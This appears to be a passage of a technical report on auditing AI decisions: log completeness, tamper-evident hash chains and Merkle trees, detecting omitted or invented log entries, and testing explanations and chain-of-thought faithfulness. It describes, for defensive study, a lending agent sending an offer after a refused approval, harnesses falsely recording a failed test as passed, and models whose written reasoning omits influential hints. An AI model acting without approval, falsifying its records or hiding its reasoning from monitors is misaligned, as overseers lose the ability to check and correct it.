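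On Tuesday at 14:10, the agent sends an offer of €60,000. An auditor can tell from the log that the approval rule applied, but not whether anyone approved the offer. The result is therefore "undecidable", a third value alongside "comply" and "violate".

Let F be the set of fields that a policy requires, and S the set of steps whose log entries could supply them. If at least one field in F is missing from every entry for the steps in S, the policy is undecidable, because a decision needs every field in F and combining the entries still leaves one out. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from what "required" means.

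Without an approval field, nobody can use the records to check whether a decision was approved, no matter how many records there are. Nor can they check any other rule about approvals, such as a rule that the approver must not have handled the application, or that an approval expires after a week. If the missing information left no trace elsewhere, nobody can recover it later.

Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strong for conditional rules. An offer of €40,000 needs no approval, so the log can prove that it complied. Compliance is undecidable only for offers above €50,000, the ones the bank wrote the rule for.

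The bank can store the approval in a separate entry, as long as both entries carry the same offer number. The approval field should always hold an explicit value, such as "not required", "requested", "granted" or "refused", because a blank could mean either that nobody approved the offer or that the software failed to store the approval. Before launching a system, its designers can write down every rule they expect someone to check, list the fields needed to check each one, and compare the list with what the system stores. This works less well for rules that require interpretation, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

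### Ten questions about a single decision

A record can contain enough to check a rule and still leave the person affected with little to go on. Brandes imagines a reader who was not present and has only the record and the items it cites. That reader should be able to explain the decision, know what others may rely on it for, work through it again and challenge it. These four uses lead to ten questions:

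1. Who asserted what?
2. Why did the matter need a decision at all?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule did they apply, and how?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does that status not establish?
8. What has to stay true for the status to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can nobody repeat?
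10. Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds?

Brandes justifies each question by removing it and asking which use of the record fails. Without the seventh question, for example, readers apply a status beyond its scope, treating an image "released" for one website as cleared for any use. Brandes wrote the questions with their own existing record format in mind and accepts that other lists are possible.

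The study also separates four properties that people tend to confuse. Conformance means that a record passes mechanical checks, such as whether the required fields are present, filled in and consistent with each other. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means that the record is true, which nobody can establish from the record alone. Merits concern whether the decision was right. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is adequate and true, even if the decision was wrong, because such a record lets a reviewer find the mistake.

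### What automatic checks miss

Organisations often check records with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have. Brandes tested their own schema on 164 variants of three invented records, each variant with a single defect. The schema rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. Of those 113, 60 had an empty field that should have answered one of the ten questions, 23 lacked a field required for that type of decision, and 30 had a broken relation between fields, such as a record dated ninety days after the decision. Three additional checks caught all 113, but Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, so we cannot use these results to estimate how well the schema or the checks would work on real records.

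Three constructed records are more informative. In the first, Brandes emptied every field that the schema allowed to be empty. The record still passed validation, although all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. It included no claim, rule, reason or way to challenge the decision.

The second record falsely reported that everyone had agreed on a label for an item in a dataset, when one person and a model had disagreed. It passed the schema and all three additional checks, and only a comparison with the labelling platform's own log would have exposed the error. The third accurately recorded a system's mistake. The system had applied a rule about changes made to a clinical trial after enrolment began, although the dates in the record showed that the change came before enrolment. This record also passed every check, but a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule again.

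Real records had similar gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and to submit a version of it to a public database. Brandes found that the database's format covered four of the ten questions fully and two partly. It had no field for the other four: why the matter needed a decision, what the restriction depended on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, and how to challenge it.

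Brandes then examined 25 statements, each from a different platform. The format has a field for explaining why an item broke a rule, but 18 statements had no free text that explained this, and under a stricter reading 24 had none. One platform had filled the mandatory field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted copying the decision date into the field for the content's date so that the upload would work. The sample is small, and 23 of the statements came from one day. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked the grades. The law requires the version sent to the user to say how to challenge the decision, and the study did not examine that version, so the absence of this information here is less serious than it looks.

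Making a field mandatory guarantees only that somebody puts something in it. A deployer who wants usable records should have people regularly read a sample of them, preferably people who took no part in the decisions.

### A record of one credit decision

In the following invented example, a bank decides most loan applications automatically but sends borderline ones to an underwriter, an employee who assesses credit risk.

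| Field | Example entry | What it helps someone find out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Personal loan of €20,000 over five years; application 4471, received 3 March, 09:14 | What the applicant asked for |
| Inputs and their sources | Net income €2,450 a month (payslip, read by software); loan repayments €610 a month (credit agency file of 1 March) | Whether the facts were right, and who supplied a wrong one |
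| Versions | Scoring model 4.2; payslip reader 1.9; lending policy of 1 February | Which software and rules were in force |
| Model output | Score of 588 | What the model contributed |
| Rule and its application | Refuse below 600, but send scores from 580 to 599 to an underwriter first; application referred | Why a person became involved |
| Main reasons for the score | Repayments high in relation to income; explanation method and version | Why the score was low, if tests support the method |
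| Human review | Underwriter 117 saw the score, reasons and payslip; opened the file at 11:02 and decided at 11:09 | Whether a person exercised judgement |
| Override | Underwriter offered €12,000 instead of refusing, because a car loan costing €180 a month ends in April; loan agreement attached | Who departed from the model's result, and on what evidence |
| Second approval | Required for overrides; manager 32 granted it at 11:31 | Whether staff followed the approval rule |
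| Outcome | €20,000 refused and €12,000 offered; letter sent at 11:40; offer open until 2 April | What the bank decided, and for how long it holds |
| Conditions and limits | Offer assumes that the car loan ends in April; refusal covers only this amount and term | What others may infer from the decision |
| Repeatability | Staff can recompute the score but not the underwriter's judgement | How far a reviewer can check the result |
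| Challenge | Credit review team, within 60 days; grounds include a wrong input or new evidence | Where to object, and how |
| Responsible people | Head of consumer lending; contact at the model's provider | Who must answer for the decision and the model |
| Later events | Customer accepted on 5 March; repayments added as they arrive | What followed from the decision |

The bank should store the inputs themselves rather than links to its customer database. If the credit agency corrects its file in June, a link would lead to the new figure, and a score calculated from the old figure in March would look like a malfunction.

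The separate entries for the model's output and the underwriter's decision make it possible to see whether human review has any effect. If an underwriter closes every file within ten seconds and never departs from the model's score, the bank is relying on the model alone, regardless of its stated policy. A record of only the final decision would hide this.

Records of successful applications need the same detail as records of refusals, because someone who suspects unequal treatment has to compare the two. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that keeps such records. Whether it allows or blocks a request, the system stores which of its parts was responsible for the decision, the policy, the evidence and the outcome.

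### What to keep, summarise and discard

Storage is a minor problem for the bank. If each record took 20 kilobytes, a million applications a year would fill 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A robot may make ten decisions a second. In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel estimates that each decision cycle of the TRACE framework produces 2 to 5 kilobytes of audit data. For robots that run around the clock, the total grows as follows:

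| Period | At 2 KB per cycle | At 5 KB per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One second (10 cycles) | 20 KB | 50 KB |
| One hour | 72 MB | 180 MB |
| One day | 1.7 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Six months (182 days) | 314 GB | 786 GB |
| Six months, 100,000 robots | 31 PB | 79 PB |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so Temel's total of "over 30 petabytes" is the bottom of the range. Robots that worked only eight hours a day would need a third as much. Temel expects compression to reduce 30 petabytes to between 2 and 5, mainly because consecutive cycles are similar, but has not tested this at scale. None of these figures includes raw camera images. The record might show that the robot detected a pedestrian at 1.5 metres, but an investigator would need the image or the laser scan to check whether the detection was correct.

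Temel proposes keeping full detail for 24 hours. After that, the operator would keep complete records only of decisions that the system had flagged, plus summaries of routine operation and a compressed archive. This plan could lose the details of an accident, because a robot cannot flag a danger it has failed to detect. If it brushes past a worker whom its sensors missed, the software treats the moment as routine. The worker may not report a sore back until two days later, when only a summary may remain. The draft standard for the ethical black box has a similar limitation, because the box overwrites its oldest records once it is full.

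Operators can reduce the risk by letting workers flag an event themselves, keeping full detail for at least a week, and preserving a random sample of routine operation. They should keep software versions, rules, approvals and overrides in full for the whole retention period, since these take up little space and nobody can reconstruct them. Routine sensor readings are the best records to summarize, and operators can delete duplicate readings.

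Data protection law, by contrast, can require operators to keep less. A robot that logs the position of nearby workers ten times a second also produces a detailed record of their movements, which a manager could use to monitor them. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records might interest the police as well. But good records can also help protect personal data. Singh and colleagues observe that to respect people's rights over their data, including the right to have it erased, a company needs to know where the data came from and where it went.

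Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, restricted access and selective recording as ways to reconcile the two, but they do not establish which of these leave a record good enough for an audit. Their own proposition shows how redaction can go wrong. If the bank deletes staff names from old records, nobody can check whether the person who approved a loan had also handled the application. Replacing each name with a consistent code, and storing the key separately under tighter access, would preserve that check. Ethnicity is harder to handle. Without it, nobody can tell from the bank's records whether refusals differ between ethnic groups, but adding it to every loan record would create a sensitive file on every customer. The bank could collect it from a sample of volunteers and keep it apart from the loan records, though the answer would be less certain.

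## Protecting records against tampering and omission

A detailed decision record is weak evidence if the organisation it might incriminate can rewrite it undetected. If a bank keeps its loan decisions in an ordinary database, an employee can change an entry months later, and a regulator who inspects the database will see only the new version. Cryptographers have had good methods for exposing such changes since the 1990s, but they have made less progress on detecting decisions that nobody recorded.

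### Hashes, chains and trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, one of the most common functions, produces a 64-character hash. The same file always produces the same hash, changing one letter produces a completely different one, and it should be practically impossible to construct two files with the same hash. Someone who kept only a document's hash can therefore check years later whether the document they receive is the original.

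In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash, so every hash also depends on all earlier entries. In the following example, a bank's lending agent needed a loan officer's approval for a large offer. The officer refused, the agent sent the offer anyway, and an employee later changed "refused" to "granted". The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

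| Entry | Text after the change | Hash stored at the time | Hash recalculated from the altered log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:50 Agent requests approval for €60,000 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | 13:58 Loan officer: granted (originally "refused") | b107 | e52c |
| 3 | 14:10 Agent sends offer | 48dd | 07b8 |
| 4 | 14:25 Customer accepts | 9a60 | c6d1 |

An auditor who recalculates the hashes finds a mismatch starting at entry 2. The employee can prevent this by also replacing the last three stored hashes with the recalculated ones, which makes the altered chain consistent. But if the bank sent its latest hash, 9a60, to the regulator that evening, a comparison will reveal the change, because the altered chain ends in c6d1. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an agent permission system that keeps this kind of log, states that only an outside copy of the hash can expose someone who rewrites the whole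 log.

The outside copy also reveals when an employee has deleted the newest entries. Entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without the other two, but that chain does not end in 9a60. According to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), the cryptographers Ma and Tsudik named this kind of deletion the truncation attack. Entries added since the last outside copy can still be deleted without detection, so a bank that sends out a hash every hour is better protected than one that does so every month.

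To check a chain, an auditor has to work through every entry, which is slow for a large log and would reveal other customers' records. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. With the same four original entries, the software first hashes each one separately to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get ab, c and d together to get cd, and ab and cd together to get a single hash, the root.

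To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the bank gives the auditor the entry and two hashes, a and cd. The auditor hashes the entry to get b, combines b with a, combines the result with cd, and compares the outcome with the root that the regulator received earlier. If the entry says "granted" instead of "refused", b is different and the computed root doesn't match the regulator's. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, or about 20 for a log of a million entries.

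A digital signature shows who issued a root. The bank signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Unless someone stole the key, the bank cannot plausibly deny having issued the root. But it can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original, so it must also give the signed root to outsiders, such as a regulator or a public log. The outsiders should compare what they receive, in case the bank gives them different roots. The bank then cannot alter, reorder or backdate an entry that the root covers without failing their checks.

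*No Decision Without a Record* traces hash-chained audit logs back at least to the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed a Merkle tree for an untrusted logger. Auditors check the logger by demanding proof that individual events are still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier versions. The design protects events recorded before the logger became dishonest, even if nobody knows when that happened. Crosby and Wallach measured speeds of more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second.

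Certificate Transparency uses their tree, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs. The system, part of the internet's infrastructure, publicly logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, so that outsiders can spot any that nobody should have issued.

### How well agents' logs are protected today

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of an agent's record on four levels:

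- Level 0 (none): someone can change entries without detection.
- Level 1 (append-only): nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them.
- Level 2 (hash-chained): changing an entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3 (signed): an outsider can verify the entries without relying on the original system.

The scale has no level for outside copies. A bank that holds its own signing key could rewrite a Level 3 log and sign it again, so a deployer should treat publishing the root as a separate requirement.

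Added delay is rarely a good reason to leave an agent's log unprotected. Aegis, the program that intercepts tool calls, reaches Level 3 with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per interception. That figure includes a network round trip and the policy check, so hashing and signing account for only part of it. In a run of 1,000 interceptions, 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

Nian and colleagues also report 617 security findings in the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. An attacker who can run commands through such a tool might also be able to alter the log. The scan did not measure how well the projects keep records. The group built the scanner itself, so independent tests would be useful.

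*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the harnesses of sixteen agent frameworks. A harness is the software that runs a model's tool calls and records what happened. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, and one of these added a checksum. A language model judged the source code, and a second model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

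### Missing and false entries

Leaving an entry out from the start does not break the chain, as deleting it later would. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a log written only by the audited party cannot show that nothing was left out. For example, an agent that needs a person's approval for every external email might send two approved emails and log both. If it also sent a third without approval and did not log it, the log would be the same.

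The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. Because the agent complied in the first history and committed a violation in the second, the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Hash chains, signatures and outside copies of the root don't change this, because they cover only the entries that the agent submitted. Brandes relies on this result to distinguish whether a record is true from whether it passes mechanical checks.

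Proving a violation is easier than proving compliance. A single authenticated email proves a violation if it does not appear in a complete list of approvals, no matter how many other entries are missing from the agent's log.

A hash chain can verify even when the records in it are false. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still verified in all 28 runs.

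Harnesses also omit events from their records unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one involving an invalid argument, left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, though the records looked complete.

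Readers are not good at spotting altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 records and asked three language models whether someone had tampered with them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

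People sometimes resist record-keeping. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe et al., 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who worked with algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the changes positive. But 23 said employees had pushed back against record-keeping or tried to evade it. One respondent described colleagues making mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit.

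Chappidi and colleagues list adjusting and falsifying records among the things that employees *may* do, and the clearest case they quote is the account of the mass changes. Brandes cites the survey as showing that some respondents described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records, which overstates the evidence. Publishing a root every day would have exposed the mass changes, because the auditor could have compared the records with earlier versions, but it would not expose an employee who entered a flattering figure from the start.

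### Getting a second account

An auditor who suspects that entries are missing or false needs an independent record for comparison. Dai and colleagues kept a second log, outside the harness's control, of every message between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. They then compared the two logs, counting entries found only in the outside log as omissions and entries found only in the harness's log as inventions or rewrites. In a test whose rules they fixed beforehand, this comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

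The outside log needs to cover actions as well as messages. In one experiment, the harness reported to the model that a failed software test had passed and wrote the same false result in its own record, so the logged messages also contained it. The test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, revealed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

A deployer that controls both logs could still falsify both, but it cannot change copies held independently by the model provider. Dai and colleagues obtained the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the test, which matched the outside log exactly.

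The services an agent calls can also provide evidence of what it did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The agent cannot forge a receipt because it does not have the service's signing key. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to the log.

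However, an action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt, and Figuera acknowledges that no service had yet adopted the scheme. A service could also collude with the agent's operator. The public log's operator might return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would still verify.

Ordinary business records can also help auditors detect omissions. In an example constructed by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four. Because the agent shared its account with people, an auditor cannot tell who sent the fourth. An additional field identifying the sending program would settle the question.

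Sequence numbers make some omissions visible. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating multi-agent systems, has independent observers number the events on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If event 41 is followed by event 43, an entry is missing. The observer has to assign the numbers, because an agent that numbered its own entries could omit an event without leaving a gap. Numbering doesn't reveal the loss of the last few entries, which leaves no gap, or actions on an unwatched channel, which never get a number.

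*No Decision Without a Record* takes a stricter approach, in which the system permits no action until it has safely stored the record. If the log fails, actions that need the system's permission cannot go ahead. This suits payments and loan offers, which can wait for storage to recover, but not a car that has to brake.

An auditor with several incomplete logs may be able to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them using capture-recapture, a method that comes from counting hidden populations. Suppose one log holds 80 actions, another holds 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log recorded 48 of the first log's 80 actions, or 60%. If it also recorded 60% of all actions, there were 60 / 0.6 = 100 in total. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

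Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this kind of estimate on a system whose logging components were repeatedly shut down and restarted. The 95% confidence interval contained the true number of unrecorded actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 90%. The result depended mostly on a record of the system's final state, which came from a different source than the other logs. Without that record, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

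The calculation assumes that the second log is as likely to record actions the first one missed as those it recorded. In one of Theodoro's simulations, increasing losses by a fifth for actions that one log could not record cut the share of correct intervals from 95% to 19%, with no sign of the problem in the result. The method also fails if someone removes the same entry from every log. Even when it works, it estimates only how many actions are missing, not which ones.

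### Recovering information after the logs are gone

Agents often write a report together, and someone then copies the text into an email without the log of who wrote what. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify which agent wrote each passage. While writing, each agent uses its own secret key to slightly change the probabilities of the words it chooses. An auditor who holds the keys later scores each stretch of text against every agent's key and looks for the points where the best-matching key changes.

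Nian and colleagues report in their overview of auditing that, with four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. On transcripts with all agent names removed, its agent-level accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, although the other methods reached at most 4.2%. An auditor could use such a result as a lead, but it would be unsafe to blame an agent's developer on that basis.

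The agents also have to cooperate before anything goes wrong by embedding the signal as they write, since nobody can add it to a finished text. Good logging is still just as necessary, because the method cannot recover tool calls or approvals and the researchers have not yet tested it against deliberate attempts to remove the signal.

### Records split between organisations

When an agent uses several companies' services, each company may hold a sound log of its own part. Merkle trees make these logs easier to combine, because a company can hand over its entries about one customer and use a published hash to prove that they belong to its log, without disclosing the rest. An investigator still has to match one company's entries with another's.

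Matching log entries by description is unreliable, since an agent may perform the same action twice. In Theodoro's simulations with IT support tasks, estimates of the number of actions were right in 95% of trials when entries carried exact identifiers, but in only 40% when the software matched entries by what the action did. Companies should therefore pass a shared identifier along with every request. A provider can ask for this in the written agreement the AI Act requires it to make with its suppliers.

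A company may also lose its part of the record. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an approval log that disappears when a company moves its storage. An auditor who then cannot find an approval should report that compliance is undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure. Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of how several parties could reach a joint verdict when each has part of the record and none is allowed to see all of it.

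### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain, which seems to conflict with people's right to have their data erased. *aiAuthZ* avoids the conflict by having the chain cover a hash of the personal data instead of the data itself. When the retention period ends, the operator deletes the data but keeps the hash and the decision, so the chain can still be verified. The operator also adds an entry recording the deletion.

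If a bank deletes an applicant's data and keeps only a record of the decision, an auditor can confirm that the bank refused application 4471 on 3 March but can't check whether the income figure was right. The bank should keep the data for as long as the applicant can challenge the decision, if data protection law allows it. The application number may also identify the applicant through other files, in which case data protection law still covers the remaining record.

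A plain hash can reveal the data. The number of plausible monthly incomes is limited, so someone could hash each one until they found a match. The bank can prevent this by appending a long random number to the data before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the data. If the bank gave the applicant a copy of the data and the number at the time of the decision, the applicant could still prove years later which income figure the bank had used.

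## Explaining a model's behaviour and testing the explanation

Even with a reliable record of a loan refusal, a bank still has to find out why its model gave the applicant a low score. Most methods for doing this are post-hoc, meaning that they construct an explanation from a finished model and one of its outputs. These methods support different claims about the model, so anyone testing an explanation first has to establish which claim to test.

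### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution methods such as SHAP give each input, or feature, a number for its contribution to one output. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it serves to share a team's earnings among its members. The method adds the features one at a time, notes how much the output changes when each one joins, and averages over every possible order. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the contribution of feature j, out of d features, as:

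φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out j, and |J| is the number of features in J. The term v(J) is the model's average output when the features in J keep the applicant's values and the software fills in the others from the rest of the data. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in J come before j.

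Suppose a model gives each applicant a risk score based on two features: high loan repayments (A) and a missed payment (B). The score is 0 with neither feature, 0.2 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 1.0 with both. The features can be added in only two orders, A then B or B then A.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| B joins first | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 |
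| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to 1.0, the full score. Under this way of dividing the score, the bank can claim that the missed payment contributed more than the repayments. Without the missed payment, the score would have fallen by 0.8, from 1.0 to 0.2, so the bank cannot claim that it would have fallen by 0.6, the missed payment's contribution. The contribution is smaller than the fall because the two features reinforce each other and the Shapley value splits the extra amount between them.

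Models that behave differently can produce the same contributions. A model that gave 0 for A alone and 0.2 for B alone would also produce contributions of 0.4 and 0.6, and so would a model that gave 0.4 for A alone and 0.6 for B alone. A second applicant with high repayments and no missed payment would score 0, 0.2 or 0.4 depending on the model, and nobody could tell which score from the first applicant's explanation.

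The contributions also depend on how the software fills in the missing features. Filling them in with another person's data can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment, and the model's output for them may mean little.

### Nearest changes and local approximations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have reversed the model's decision. In the usual formulation, the software looks for the smallest such change. If x is the applicant's data, c(x) the decision and δ a change to the data, the problem is:

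minimise ‖δ‖ such that c(x + δ) ≠ c(x)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Take an applicant who repays €610 a month on other loans and whose score of 588 fell short of a cut-off of 600. The explanation might be that the application would have passed with repayments of €550.

Anyone with access to the model can check this claim by changing the figure and running the model again. This kind of explanation is also close to what the EU Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. But it does not show that repayments were the main reason for the refusal, since a higher income might have worked as well. Which change is "smallest" also depends on the units, because someone has to decide whether €60 of repayments is a bigger change than another year in the same job. Günther and colleagues add that the software usually searches by rules of thumb, so it may miss a smaller change.

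A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one near a single case. LIME creates many variants of the application, runs the complex model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the closest variants the most weight. The formula indicates roughly how the model behaves for similar applicants. Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that tiny differences between inputs can produce very different explanations even when the prediction stays the same. Two applicants with nearly identical files could then receive different reasons for the same refusal.

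### Removing inputs and planting influences

If an explanation identifies the inputs that mattered, removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when researchers delete the identified inputs, and a large fall supports the explanation. Sufficiency is the fall when they delete everything else, and a small fall supports the explanation. For attributions, researchers can also measure infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs when they alter the inputs.

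These criteria can rank explanations differently. In a hypothetical case, a model gives an applicant a risk score of 1.0. Low income alone produces a score of 0.6, as do missed payments alone or the two together. A short job history adds 0.4, but only if at least one of the other two factors is present.

| The explanation names | Score with only this input | Score without this input |
|---|---|---|
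| Low income | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Short job history | 0 | 0.6 |

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests rank the two explanations differently, though both results describe the model correctly. The explanation that names low income ranks higher on sufficiency because income alone preserves more of the score. The one that names job history ranks higher on comprehensiveness because deleting income does not change the score while missed payments remain.

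Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "accurately represents the model" leaves several choices open, including which comparisons to make and how to combine the results, and that the explanation's purpose has to settle them. They apply this to the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants, examining a bank's proposed procedure for picking reasons by their average attribution. The law and its purposes support some of the procedure's choices and leave others unresolved. A lender that calls its explanations faithful should therefore choose its test before seeing the results and state which test it used.

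Removal tests check inputs that an explanation has named. To find out whether the explanation left something out, researchers run the model with and without an extra piece of information, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the addition. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions the addition if and only if it influenced the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the decision, and unsound if it cites a factor that had no influence.

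| | Explanation mentions the addition | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| The addition changed the decision | Faithful | Incomplete |
| The addition made no difference | Unsound | Faithful |

Some tests use only the cases where the addition changed the decision. A model that mentioned every addition, relevant or not, would get a perfect score on them.

### How far to trust a language model's stated reasoning

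A language model can write its own explanation, either as a chain of thought before it answers or as a justification afterwards. This is the easiest kind of explanation to obtain and to read.

*Lie to Me* (2026) planted hints in questions put to twelve reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 responses, and a language model used as a judge classified 7,161 of these (69.7%) as acknowledging the hint in the written reasoning. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with the older DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. A second scoring method put the average at 82.6%, so the choice of judge alone changed the result by 13 percentage points. Under either method, an investigator who finds no mention of a factor in the written reasoning has only weak evidence that it did not affect the answer.

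*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual reasoning steps by removing one at a time and counting it as necessary if the answer changed. In general-purpose models from several companies, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the figure was between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Grok-4 did worse on one task with its reasoning mode on than off.

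An unnecessary step can still be true, as when someone adds up a column of numbers twice. The low figures matter more to a person contesting a decision, because refuting one step of the model's reasoning may not change the outcome if the model would have given the same answer without that step.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that a model's explanations of its own answers help a predictor guess how it will answer a slightly different question. In one of the paper's examples, however, the explanation misled the predictor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000, citing her occupation as the dominant factor. When the question instead described a Black, divorced woman with the same occupation, the model reversed its answer. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both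 details changed together, the example doesn't establish which of them mattered, but a lender may not use either and would need to know if the model had. Explanations can therefore be useful on average and still omit prohibited factors.

Language models are also poor at naming the change that would have reversed their own decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between changes that work and changes that are small. By default, the models proposed changes so large that they would obviously reverse the answer, which made them of little use. At worst, the proposals were misleading about how much would have to change to reverse the decision. Prompting the models to predict their own response first did not significantly help. Before telling anyone that a change would reverse a decision, a deployer can check by running the model on the changed input.

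The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit models' explanations of their own answers, and cites evidence that asking for such an explanation can make the answers less accurate. A test that asks for an explanation may therefore examine a different decision from the one in dispute. Requesting the explanation after the decision avoids this, but the model may then simply construct a case for the answer it has already given.

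Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. More of what determines an answer may therefore happen inside the model without being written down.

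### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network as it processes an input. One of their main methods is circuit discovery, which they use to look for a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. A provider could use the result to claim that a certain part of the model produces that behaviour, and it has a reason to do so because the AI Act requires providers to document the system's general logic.

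In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would file the same claim. He used GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by current standards, and the standard task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. An analyst has to make seven choices, such as how to disable parts of the network and how to measure the effect. Mahale took the options for each choice from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file.

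The statement differed in 73.2% of pairs of analyses. The most common statement, at 41.1%, located the behaviour in the network's early layers, and the second most common, at 28.5%, located it in the late layers. Requiring everyone to use the same measure of effect reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale removed circuit size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still conflicted. Randomly chosen circuits conflicted in 38.2% of pairs, so the method finds something real about the model, but not consistently enough for a regulator to rely on one analyst's filing.

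The study covers one small model and one task. Because the exclusions were uneven, about half of the remaining analyses use the same measure of effect. The study also treats every published setting as defensible. A standards body might rule out the weaker settings, but it would have to fix several choices at once, since fixing any single one was not enough.

Another approach translates a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it works, into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model. One copy writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, on the reasoning that a description that makes this possible must contain much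 of the original information.

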